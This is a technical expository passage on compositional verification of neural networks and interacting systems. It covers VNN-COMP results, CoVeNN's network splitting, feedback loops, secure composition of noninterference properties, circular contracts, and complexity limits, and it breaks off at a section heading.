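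An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 24 regular sets and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

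Entrants vote on which problems belong in the regular track, and proposers choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling, so a success rate of 94 per cent does not mean that verification is nearly solved. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of those allow a change to a single pixel. The two vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images, have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

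Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One image classifier in the 2026 competition classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and 66 per cent of the images had a proof that small changes would not affect the correct answer. Another of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified only 57 per cent correctly, and 35 per cent had a proof.

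These tools usually analyse the whole network at once. One set of problems involves a database index that was originally several small networks, with the first choosing which of the others to run. The tools could not readily handle that choice. To make verification possible, the problem set instead uses a single larger network trained to do the same job, which gives up the existing decomposition.

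### Cutting a network to fit in memory

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a system that starts with a whole deep network, cuts it into a chain of smaller networks and gives each one to an existing verification tool. These tools rely on graphics processors (GPUs), and a deep network can exhaust a GPU's memory.

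CoVeNN accepts any cut that intercepts every route from the earlier part to the later one. A route that bypassed the interface would make the contract incomplete, and many image classifiers are residual networks, which have shortcuts around blocks of layers. CoVeNN gives priority to cuts at the inputs of layers and cuts that the fewest numbers cross. It also gives priority to later cuts and the largest parts that the tool can handle, which keeps the number of interfaces low.

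Cutting where the interface is narrow can avoid the problem with the two wires. A cut between the two parts crosses both wires and loses the relation between them. A cut just before part one copies x crosses only one wire, so the tool can derive that the two copies are equal. But a network may not have a narrow place to cut. A cut between two layers of a transformer crosses the residual stream of every token, so with 100 tokens and a 768-dimensional stream, the interface has 76,800 numbers.

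After choosing the cuts, CoVeNN works through the chain as follows:

1. It asks the tool for a range that certainly contains each output of the first part.
2. It uses those ranges as the assumption for the second part, and continues to the end of the chain.
3. If the last part satisfies the required property, the proof is complete.
4. If it doesn't, CoVeNN tries to narrow the ranges at the interfaces and checks the last part again, for up to four rounds.

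Suppose CoVeNN has shown that a number y at an interface is between 0 and 20, but the next part is only known to be safe when y is below 18. CoVeNN searches for inputs that make y as small or as large as possible, and finds values from 6 to 12. It can't use that range as the next part's assumption, because the search may have missed an input that gives 13, which would violate the assumption. It therefore tries a range between the two, such as the halfway one, from 3 to 16.

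The tool now tries to prove that y is at least 3 and at most 16. Suppose it proves the lower limit but can show only that y exceeds 16 by no more than 1. CoVeNN then raises the upper limit to 17. The resulting range, 3 to 17, is narrower than the original, fully proved, and good enough for the next part. The search provides limits to try, but the proof does not depend on it.

Narrowing the ranges takes time, so CoVeNN does it only for the neurons with the widest ranges. It proved the most properties when it selected 128 neurons in each round. With 64 it narrowed too little and proved 83, while with 256 it often ran out of time and proved 91 or 92. Each number still has its own range, so narrowing cannot recover a relation such as a = b. In the two-wire example, the search would find values from −1 to 1 on both wires, so CoVeNN could not narrow either range.

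### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Duong and colleagues prove that CoVeNN's answer is correct whenever it reports a proof. Let γ₀ be the condition on the network's input, γ_K the required property of its output, and γ₁ to γ_K₋₁ the ranges at the interfaces. If ⟨γₖ₋₁, Nₖ, γₖ⟩ holds for every part Nₖ, then ⟨γ₀, N, γ_K⟩ holds for the whole network N. The proof follows one input through the chain, as in the sequential rule. A second theorem shows that a limit adjusted in the narrowing step is still valid.

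CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown". An "unknown" result does not show that the property is false, because the ranges may instead have been too loose or time may have run out.

The theorem also assumes that the underlying tool never reports a false proof. A false proof at any link would invalidate the conclusion about the whole chain, but an invalid counterexample wouldn't affect CoVeNN, which uses only the proofs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the tool that worked best inside CoVeNN, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. The published count does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

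Many tools reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding can differ between machines. VNN-COMP's organisers told entrants in 2025 that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not cover the program that runs, at least when the result is very close to the limit.

### Results on seven networks

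Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties, 20 for each of seven networks, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory and a time limit of one hour per property. Four of the networks were residual networks that classify small images, and three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it.

The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved. The last two columns are for NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN run on the whole network. Both CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT to analyse the parts.

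| Network | Layers | Parts | CoVeNN | CoVeNN without narrowing | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 1–2 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
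| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

Duong and colleagues' conference slides give the same totals for CoVeNN, for CoVeNN without narrowing and for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN's total and the results for each network come from the version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* submitted for review.

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT, but this large improvement depends on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues deliberately chose networks that existing tools could not handle. The smallest classifier fitted in memory, so CoVeNN did not split it and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. In a separate test, both tools could handle classifiers of up to nine blocks but ran out of memory at 12. A larger GPU would presumably raise that limit and reduce CoVeNN's advantage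 on these networks, though some deeper network would still be too large.

On the 110-layer classifier, CoVeNN proved 13 properties using the separate ranges from its first pass, and narrowing those ranges did not help it prove the other seven. On the 56-layer classifier, narrowing about 6 per cent of the neurons' ranges by about 5 per cent doubled the number of proofs from 9 to 18. The basic autoencoder needed about 90 per cent of its ranges narrowed by almost a third. The amount of detail a contract needs therefore varies greatly between networks, and these results do not give engineers a way to predict it.

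With α,β-CROWN analysing the parts, CoVeNN proved 59 properties instead of 95. It did almost as well on the classifiers but much worse on two of the autoencoders, probably because some of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support a layer type those autoencoders use. For 42 of the 140 properties, no method found a proof and nobody knows of a counterexample.

CoVeNN meets the four premises of a compositional argument in an unusual way. Its parts don't have to mean anything to a person, because a computer analyses them. The interface is complete because every route between parts passes through a cut, and the combining rule has been proved. Most of the remaining difficulty is in making each part small enough for the tool without losing too much information at the cuts. Whether splitting a system this way reduces the total work, as opposed to the memory, is a separate question that researchers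 have also studied for ordinary software.

### From robustness to safety

All 140 properties concern robustness to small changes in an image. For the classifiers, the property is that

N(x) = N(x ± p) for every change p up to a limit ε,

where x is one particular image and N(x) is the class that the network assigns to it. For the autoencoders, the property is that the reconstruction of a slightly altered image stays within a fixed distance of the original image.

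Such a proof covers far more cases than anyone could test. Each image given to the classifiers consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value could move up or down by one step out of 256, a proof would cover roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁶ altered images. But they would all look almost identical to a person, and the proof would not cover a different photograph of the same object. A robust answer can also be wrong. If the network mistakes a particular dog for a cat, a proof of robustness shows that it will keep making that mistake when the picture changes slightly.

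Size is a further obstacle. The 110-layer classifier has 706,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Even with unlimited memory, the method would need mathematical formulas for a condition A on the inputs and a condition G on the outputs. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can write down which manoeuvres are wrong when another aircraft approaches from a given direction, and one of the competition's oldest sets of problems does this for 45 small networks. Nobody has an equivalent formula for whether a language model's advice is honest or harmless.

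One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small classifiers that recognise, for example, when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first converts the sentence into a list of numbers, so the system is a chain of two parts. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The verification tools then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

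That would establish the second contract in the chain, with the box as I. The first contract would have to be that the language model puts every rewording of the sentence inside the box, but this was established only for the generated rewordings. A person could word the sentence in a way that lands outside the box, and the proof about the classifier would then not apply.

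## Parts in a loop: when outputs come back as inputs

The rule for chains works because no part's output ever comes back to it. In a loop, no part comes first, and what each part receives depends on how the other responded to its earlier output, just as the heater and the cooler each responded to the other's effect on the air in the room. A language model forms a loop when it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Two agents that answer each other's messages also form a loop.

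### The factor around a loop

Suppose one part multiplies a signal by 0.8 and passes it to a second part, which multiplies it by 0.9 and passes it back. After one trip round the loop, the signal is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times its original size. If the first part also receives a constant outside input of 1, its total input is 1 at first, then 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, then 1 + 0.72 × 1.72 ≈ 2.24. The total input x settles where x = 1 + 0.72x, so x = 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

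If the second part multiplies by 1.5 instead, the loop factor is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the signal grows without limit.

| Trips round the loop | Signal with factor 0.72 | Signal with factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 32 |
| 50 | 3.57 | about 54,600 |

In a chain, the same two parts would turn an input of 1 into 1.2 and stop there. The part that multiplies by 1.5 is harmless alone. It would also be harmless in a loop with a part that multiplies by 0.6, because the combined factor would be 0.9 and the signal would settle at ten times the input. Solving the equation is not enough to tell these cases apart, because with a factor of 1.2, x = 1 + 1.2x still has a solution, −5, but the signal moves away from it.

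The small-gain theorem extends this reasoning to parts that do more than multiply. A part has gain g if the size of its output is never more than g times the size of its input. Let u be the outside input, e the signal entering the first part, and ‖e‖ the size of that signal over time, such as its largest value. Then

‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + g₁g₂‖e‖, so ‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖/(1 − g₁g₂) whenever g₁g₂ < 1.

The theorem holds only if the gains apply to every signal that can occur in the loop and the analyst measures size the same way for both parts. The loop must also have a well-defined signal that stays finite over any finite time, and each part's output must depend only on its present and past inputs. The proof needs these last conditions because rearranging the inequality is valid only if ‖e‖ is finite, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. The proof therefore applies the inequality up to some time T,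 then notes that the resulting bound is the same for every T.

A loop can be stable even if its gains multiply to more than 1. Suppose the signal is a pair of numbers (u, v). The first part doubles u and sets v to 0, and the second doubles v and sets u to 0. The gains multiply to 4, but every signal disappears after one trip. Gains don't measure direction in a chain either, but loose bounds are a bigger problem in a loop. If an analyst can show only that two networks each magnify differences by at most a factor of 3, a chain of the two still has a bound of 9, but the small-gain theorem gives no bound for the loop.

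### Two secure systems that leak together

Feedback can also reveal information that neither part reveals alone. Noninterference is the security property that secret inputs make no difference to what an unprivileged observer can see. In a deterministic system, this means that deleting the secret inputs would leave the public outputs unchanged. Many systems are nondeterministic, for example in the timing of their messages. One definition for such systems requires every public observation to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

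According to *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002), Daryl McCullough was the first to show, in a 1987 paper, that systems can each have a property of this kind and lose it when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives a simple example. System A sends and receives secret messages and counts them. At an unpredictable moment it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on the count. This output tells an observer nothing about the secret inputs, because A also sends secret messages at random, and one extra message changes the answer.

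System B does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. Suppose A's secret outputs and its "stop" go to B, and B's secret outputs go to A. Each secret message between them now adds one to both counts. If they exchange five and none come from outside, both output "odd". If one more secret message reaches A from outside, A outputs "even" and B outputs "odd". An observer who sees two different answers therefore knows that an odd number of secret messages came from outside. A's random messages no longer hide this, because B counts them too, so they don't affect whether the two answers differ.

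Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to what happens when a secret message arrives just before "stop". The message has no public effect by itself, but it changes B's response to "stop". McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which divides a system's internal state into a public part and a secret part and makes three demands:

1. The system accepts any input at any time, because a refusal would reveal something about its state.
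2. If two states have the same public part and receive the same public inputs, the system can end up with the same public part in both cases, whatever secret inputs arrive as well.
3. If the system can produce certain public outputs from one of these states, it can produce the same ones from the other and again end up with the same public part.

Secret messages can therefore never change the public part. System B fails because every secret message changes its count, which belongs to the public part since it affects a public output.

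Connecting restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system. McCullough (1990) calls this a hookup property in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. The proof proceeds one event at a time, as the proof about the LFI sandbox did. If two states of the connected pair agree in their public parts, A can publicly match from one state any output it can produce from the other. B receives that output as an input, and by the second demand, B's public parts still agree. This holds whether or not B later replies to A, so a loop causes no difficulty.

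A restrictive system can even include a program that nobody has analysed, as long as the surrounding system never lets it produce a public output. Brackin and colleagues conclude that a malicious program in this position cannot leak secrets. An engineer could apply the same reasoning to a neural network, but it would cover only secrecy.

### Which connections preserve noninterference

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994) compares four versions of noninterference for two systems placed side by side, in a chain and in a loop. Each version concerns a system's possible histories, which are complete records of its inputs and outputs. The table shows what happens when both systems satisfy the same version.

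| Property | What must be a possible history | Side by side | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The secret events of any history with the public events of any other | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Noninference | Any history with all its secret events deleted | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Generalized noninterference | The secret inputs of any history with the public events of any other, with secret outputs free to change | Preserved | Preserved | Not always |
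| Generalized noninference | The public events of any history with no secret inputs, and secret outputs free to change | Preserved | Preserved | Not always |

In a chain, changing the first system's history works if the second system can accept the new output. In a loop, the second system's reply must also match the input that the first receives in its changed history. Adjusting the second system's history to fit the first's may require changing the first's again, and these adjustments may never end.

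McLean illustrates this with McCullough's original example, in which systems A and B process secret messages and answer each message. When a public "cancel" passes from A to B, either system may output "nothing to cancel" if it has no message in progress. Suppose an idle system does so half the time. McLean considers systems so fast that either one, used alone, would always finish its messages before "cancel" arrived. Each would then output "nothing to cancel" half the time whatever its secret inputs were, so neither would leak anything.

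In the loop, A and B each take the other's answers as new messages. A single secret message from outside therefore keeps circulating, and one of the two systems is always processing it.

| Systems that output "nothing to cancel" | No secret message | One secret message circulating |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0% |
| A only | 25% | 25% |
| B only | 25% | 25% |
| Neither | 25% | 50% |

Each run can leak about a sixth of a bit, so with efficient coding, fewer than a thousand runs could leak a 128-bit encryption key. Neither system leaks anything on its own, so the leak comes entirely from connecting them. McLean recommends avoiding feedback where possible.

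Separability and noninference are safe in loops, but they rule out some harmless designs. A system that keeps a secret log of public activity has neither property, although the log reveals nothing to the public. To allow such logs, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define a weaker property that connected systems still preserve. Researchers have also found weaker alternatives to restrictiveness that remain safe in loops, and Mantel's version requires engineers to prove less about each part.

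Another approach is to keep generalized noninterference and restrict the loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved under composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. As Mantel describes the method, every loop that carries secret messages needs a component that delays them until after the next public event. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved in *How and why feedback composition fails* that only feedback between two components can destroy generalized noninterference. According to Mantel, a loop with at least three components preserves it, whatever the delay.

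Both remedies add a place outside A and B where the circulating message can be, either a delay or a third component. While the message is there, A and B can both output "nothing to cancel", so this observation no longer rules out a secret message. But these properties concern only what is possible, and a secret message can still make the observation less likely. If the message spends a third of its time in each of the three places, both systems output "nothing to cancel" in one run out of twelve instead of one out of four, so someone who watched many runs could still detect it.

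### What practical tools enforce

Tools that check programs for leaks usually enforce a more lenient condition than these. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* lists JSFlow, Jif, SPARK Examiner and several others that enforce progress-insensitive noninterference, which means that secrets must not affect the content of public outputs but may affect whether the program keeps producing them. This condition is popular because it is hard to check that a loop always ends.

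Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two programs can each satisfy this condition and still leak when they run in parallel under a fair scheduler, which keeps giving both of them turns. Suppose the first program gets stuck if a secret bit is 1 and publicly sends "go" if it is 0. The second program handles no secrets. It outputs 0 repeatedly until it receives "go", after which it outputs 1. Each program satisfies the condition on its own, but together they eventually output a 1 if the secret bit is 0 and output 0 forever if it is 1. The second program's public output therefore reveals whether the first got stuck, even though the second sends nothing back to the first.

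The stricter progress-sensitive condition also forbids secrets from affecting whether public outputs continue. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld find that this condition is preserved when components are composed, whether or not the scheduler is fair. This matters if developers extend designs such as CaMeL, which tags data with its permitted readers, to several agents running at once. Checking each agent's messages separately would not be enough if another agent can respond to a missing message.

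### Circular contracts

Contracts in a loop often depend on each other. Suppose two parts exchange numbers, and each has the contract that its output stays between 0 and 10 if its input does. These contracts don't guarantee that both outputs stay in that range, because the argument that they do is circular. If both parts copy their inputs without delay, both can output 50 without breaking their contracts, since neither received a valid input.

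The conclusion becomes valid if each part's contract guarantees that its next output will be in range as long as all its inputs so far have been in range, and if this guarantee also covers the first output. Suppose some output does go out of range. Every output before the first bad one was in range, so the part that produced the bad one had received only valid inputs and has broken its contract. Therefore, if both parts keep their contracts, no output ever goes out of range. The delay is essential, because without it two outputs could go wrong at the same moment, each depending on the other.

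This argument works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. It fails for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Suppose a buyer's software will eventually pay if the goods eventually arrive, and a seller's software will eventually ship if the payment eventually arrives. If the buyer never pays and the seller never ships, both have kept their contracts, since neither condition came true. There is also no first failure, because on any given day the payment might still arrive later.

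One solution is to make one promise unconditional, for example by having the buyer always pay a deposit. Another is to replace "eventually" with deadlines in a definite order. If the seller ships by day 5 unless the buyer has already missed a deadline, and the buyer pays by day 10 unless the seller has already missed one, the argument about the first failure works again. In larger systems these dependencies can be hard to find. For machines that exchange messages through unlimited queues, no general procedure can detect every case of them waiting for each other forever.

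This method doesn't work for noninterference. McLean explains that the best-known rule for combining such contracts, by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, applies to properties that an analyst can check one history at a time. Noninterference depends on which other histories are possible. For example, a system that outputs random public numbers leaks nothing. If a programmer implements it by repeating the last secret input as the "random" number, the new system produces only histories that the original allowed, but it reveals its secrets.

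### A neural network in the loop

Self-driving cars contain loops with a learned part, because what the camera sees depends on how the car has just steered. Suppose a network estimates the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and ordinary software then corrects half of the estimated distance. Let d be the true distance in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left, r the network's error, and w a sideways push from the wind or the road. After one step the distance is

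d′ = d − ½(d + r) + w = ½d − ½r + w.

Suppose the network's error is at most 0.2 metres whenever the car is within 0.4 metres of the centre, and the push is at most 0.1 metres per step. A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre will then be at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 metres from it after the next step, and therefore after every later step. If the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, it stays in its lane.

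This is a valid circular contract. The network is accurate as long as the car is near the centre, and the car stays near the centre as long as the network has been accurate so far. The proof needs only one fact about the network, so the network's size does not matter. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, the 2018 proposal for vehicles, relies on such contracts.

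That one fact is hard to establish. Nobody has a formula for all the images a camera might record from 0.3 metres right of the centre, so a verification tool can't prove the error limit for all of them. Engineers can measure the error on recorded drives, but this gives statistical evidence, and only for roads, weather and cameras like those in the recordings. The limit on w is a further assumption about the world, which no analysis of the network can support.

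Feedback also makes test results harder to interpret. If the network is wrong by 2 metres just once, the car can end up 1.3 metres from the centre and outside its lane. The camera then records a view that is rare in recordings of normal driving, and the network may be even less accurate on it. Accuracy on recorded images may be a reasonable guide for a chain, where a mistake on one image does not affect which image comes next, but in a loop one mistake can lead to the inputs that cause another.

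The proof can fail even when the error grows gradually. If the error could reach 0.2 metres plus 1.2 metres for every metre the car is off centre, the factor on d would rise from 0.5 to as much as 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the small-gain argument would give no bound. The network's contract must therefore state how its error depends on the car's position, which an average over all test images does not show.

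Engineers can reduce their dependence on the network by limiting the effect of its output. Suppose the software caps each estimate at 0.4 metres in either direction. A single wrong estimate can then move a car from 0.4 metres off centre to at most 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 metres, which is still inside the lane. Two in a row could move it to 1 metre and out of the lane. The limit protects against isolated mistakes whatever their cause, but not against fog that makes the network wrong for several seconds.

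A network is easier to specify when its inputs are a few measurements instead of images. If it sets the dose of an insulin pump from recent blood-sugar readings, a verification tool may be able to prove that the dose stays within certain limits for every reading in a given range. The main uncertainty is then about the patient's body. To prove that blood sugar stays at a safe level, engineers need equations for how it responds to insulin, and limits on meals and on the sensor's error. The proof applies to a real patient only if the equations describe that patient well enough.

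Verification tools can follow such a loop by calculating a range of possible states after each step and using it as the input for the next. This turns the loop into a long chain, and small over-approximations accumulate. If they widen the range by an extra 1 per cent every five minutes, it is almost 18 times too wide after a day. A range that the system never leaves, like the 0.4 metres around the centre of the lane, avoids this problem because checking one step is enough for all later ones. But such a range may be hard to find, and it has to describe the network, the software and the world together.

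## How hard it is to predict a whole made of simple parts

For some systems, even when each part is very simple, no procedure can always work out what the parts will do together or find a contract or a range that they never leave. The standard example is a machine with two stacks.

### From one stack to two

A stack is a pile of symbols that a machine can access only from the top, by adding a symbol or removing one. A controller with one stack and a fixed number of states can check whether the brackets in a text match by adding a symbol for every opening bracket and removing one for every closing bracket. Although the stack can grow without limit, an algorithm can find every state the controller can reach.

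The algorithm fills in a table of pairs of controller states. The pair (p, q) belongs in the table if the machine can get from p to q and leave the stack as it found it, without removing anything that was there at the start. Every pair (p, p) belongs, and two rules supply the rest:

- If the machine can add a symbol and move from p to p′, the pair (p′, q′) is in the table, and the machine can remove that symbol and move from q′ to q, then (p, q) belongs too.
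- If (p, q) and (q, r) are in the table, then so is (p, r).

A controller with 100 states has only 10,000 pairs of states, so the table is soon complete. The algorithm then only has to account for symbols that the machine adds and never removes. Decomposition works especially well here because one entry covers everything that can happen between adding a symbol and removing it, however long that takes.

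The table doesn't work for a machine with two stacks. While a symbol sits on one stack, the machine can change the other in unlimited ways, and its later behaviour may depend on any of them. No other algorithm works for every such machine either, because two stacks can imitate the tape of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a controller that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the current one, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the current cell and everything to its right, with the current cell on top. If the tape reads 1 0 1 1 0 and the machine is at the third cell, the left stack holds 0, 1 and the right stack holds 1, 1, 0, both listed from the top.

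| Step | Left stack, top first | Right stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Write 0 and move right | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Move left | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

If a stack runs out, the controller treats the missing cell as blank. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. Two-stack machines can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can do this for every two-stack machine either. An analyst could predict the controller with either stack alone but have no general method for predicting it with both.

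Message passing alone can cause the same problem, as Brand and Zafiropulo showed in 1983 for two machines, each with a fixed number of states, that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length. For example, machine B might return every message it gets, while machine A sends out the contents of a Turing machine's tape, symbol by symbol, with a marker at the current position. When the symbols come back, A changes the ones next to the marker and sends everything out again, so the messages in transit serve as the tape. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such pair, whether the two machines will end up waiting for each other forever, and inspecting B alone would show only that it copies its input.

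### Finite memory and joint states

These proofs rule out a single method that works for all machines, but people can still prove what a particular machine does, so some real systems made of interacting parts can be predicted. Engineers can also refuse to run programs that are hard to check, as LFI's verifier does.

The proofs also depend on unlimited storage, and real stacks and queues are finite. A machine with finite memory and no outside input or randomness must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. In principle, an analyst could run it until that happens and know its whole future. But a single kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, so reaching a repeat could take too long to be practical.

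The time needed to check every joint state grows quickly as parts are added, because each new part multiplies the number of joint states by its own number of states. The table is based on parts with 10 states each and a computer that checks a billion joint states per second.

| Parts | States, counted part by part | Joint states, at most | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
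| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 150 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 20 | 200 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |

If the 20 parts did not interact and each could change state at any time, the analyst could check them separately, for a total of only 200 states. The analyst has to do more than this only because the parts interact, which can make some joint states impossible and others reachable only after many steps.

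Deciding whether such a system can get from its starting state to a given joint state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. This problem is in PSPACE because a search doesn't have to store all 10²⁰ states. It could store one joint state as 20 digits, guess each next step, and count the steps with about 20 more digits. A general theorem shows that a computer can solve the problem without guessing if it uses more memory, up to roughly the square of that amount.

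"Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into this one, so this one is among the hardest in the class. The reason is similar to the argument about stacks. If one part acts as the controller and each of the others acts as a memory cell, together they can imitate any program that fits in that much memory. Most researchers expect the worst cases to take exponential time, though nobody has proved it.

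Suppose an odometer has 20 wheels of ten digits each, and each wheel advances when all the wheels to its right roll over from 9 to 0. Starting from all zeros, it passes through all 10²⁰ readings before it returns to zero, so a step-by-step search for the reading with all nines would take the full 3,200 years. But anyone who understands carrying can tell immediately that the odometer will reach all nines, and after how many steps. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst cases of a whole family of systems, so a particular member with a regular structure may be easy to predict.

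### A logic puzzle made of ReLUs

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. A verification tool checks whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is an input that leads to a forbidden output, which can be confirmed by running the network once. Finding such an input may be much harder, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

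A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with a list of clauses such as "a or not b", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(b − a)

equals 0 if a is false and b is true, and 1 for the other three combinations, so it computes the clause. Longer clauses work similarly. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes

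x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for every input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of the clause terms minus the sum of these penalties. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly settle this for every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and with it every problem in NP.

Each neuron in this network is easy to understand, but the puzzle is hard because its clauses share variables, so a choice that satisfies one clause may violate another. A trained network need not resemble a hard puzzle. The best tools settled most of the problems in the 2026 verification competition, even though the general problem is NP-complete. But it is unclear whether large trained networks are more like the odometer or the puzzle.

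### Learning what to assume about a neighbour

Splitting a system should help if the analyst can replace most of it with something smaller. To check one part, M₁, without including all of the other part, M₂, a tool needs a contract for M₁ whose assumption about M₂ is simpler than M₂ but still true of it. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried this kind of reasoning on large problems in *You assume, we guarantee* and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified modules.

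A computer can search for the assumption. In the slides *Automating Compositional Verification*, Dimitra Giannakopoulou of NASA's Ames Research Center illustrates this search with two components, Input and Output. Input takes in an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output delivers the item and then acknowledges it. The system must alternate between taking in an item and delivering one.

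1. A learning algorithm asks whether Input would be safe with certain short sequences of events, and uses the answers to guess an assumption about Output.
2. The initial guess allows Output to acknowledge an item without delivering it. A model checker, which is a tool that explores every state of a model, finds that Input could then take in two items in a row.
3. The algorithm revises its guess to forbid this, and the model checker confirms that Input is now safe.
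4. The model checker also confirms that Output satisfies the revised assumption, so the property holds for the pair.

The tool makes at most as many guesses as there are states in the smallest machine that describes the weakest sufficient assumption. The method is therefore fast if M₁ depends on only a few facts about M₂. If M₁ depends on nearly everything M₂ does, the assumption can become about as complicated as M₂, and the tool has to find it as well as check it.

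Giannakopoulou reports large savings on some spacecraft software. In a model of a docking system with four types of sensor, checking the whole system ran out of memory after more than 13 million states. When split, the check finished in seconds and explored at most 60,000 states at once. For a planetary rover's software, an assumption with six states cut the memory needed to check 8,000 lines of Java by more than a factor of three. But she calls the techniques "not a panacea" and says they work well when the assumptions and the sets of shared events are small.

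### Trying every way to split

A few successes can't show how often splitting helps, because the engineer may have been lucky in the choice of systems or of where to split them. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) ruled out a lucky choice of split by trying every way of splitting each of their systems in two. A system with n components has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such splits, or 511 for ten components. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, generated the assumptions automatically, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks.

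Even the best two-way split verified a property on a larger system than whole-system checking could in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh had helped develop the learning method at NASA, which makes this negative result more convincing. The result doesn't cover splits into three or more parts, and a different verifier or a better way of finding assumptions might do better.

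Exponential growth helps to explain why the gains were so small. Cobleigh's thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, notes that the resources needed for this kind of checking can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Suppose a tool can store 10 million states and each additional task multiplies the number of states by ten. The tool can then handle seven tasks. If splitting the system reduced the states the tool had to store by a factor of a hundred, it could handle nine. Splitting gives a much larger benefit only if it prevents the states from multiplying with each added task.

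### Lamport's objection

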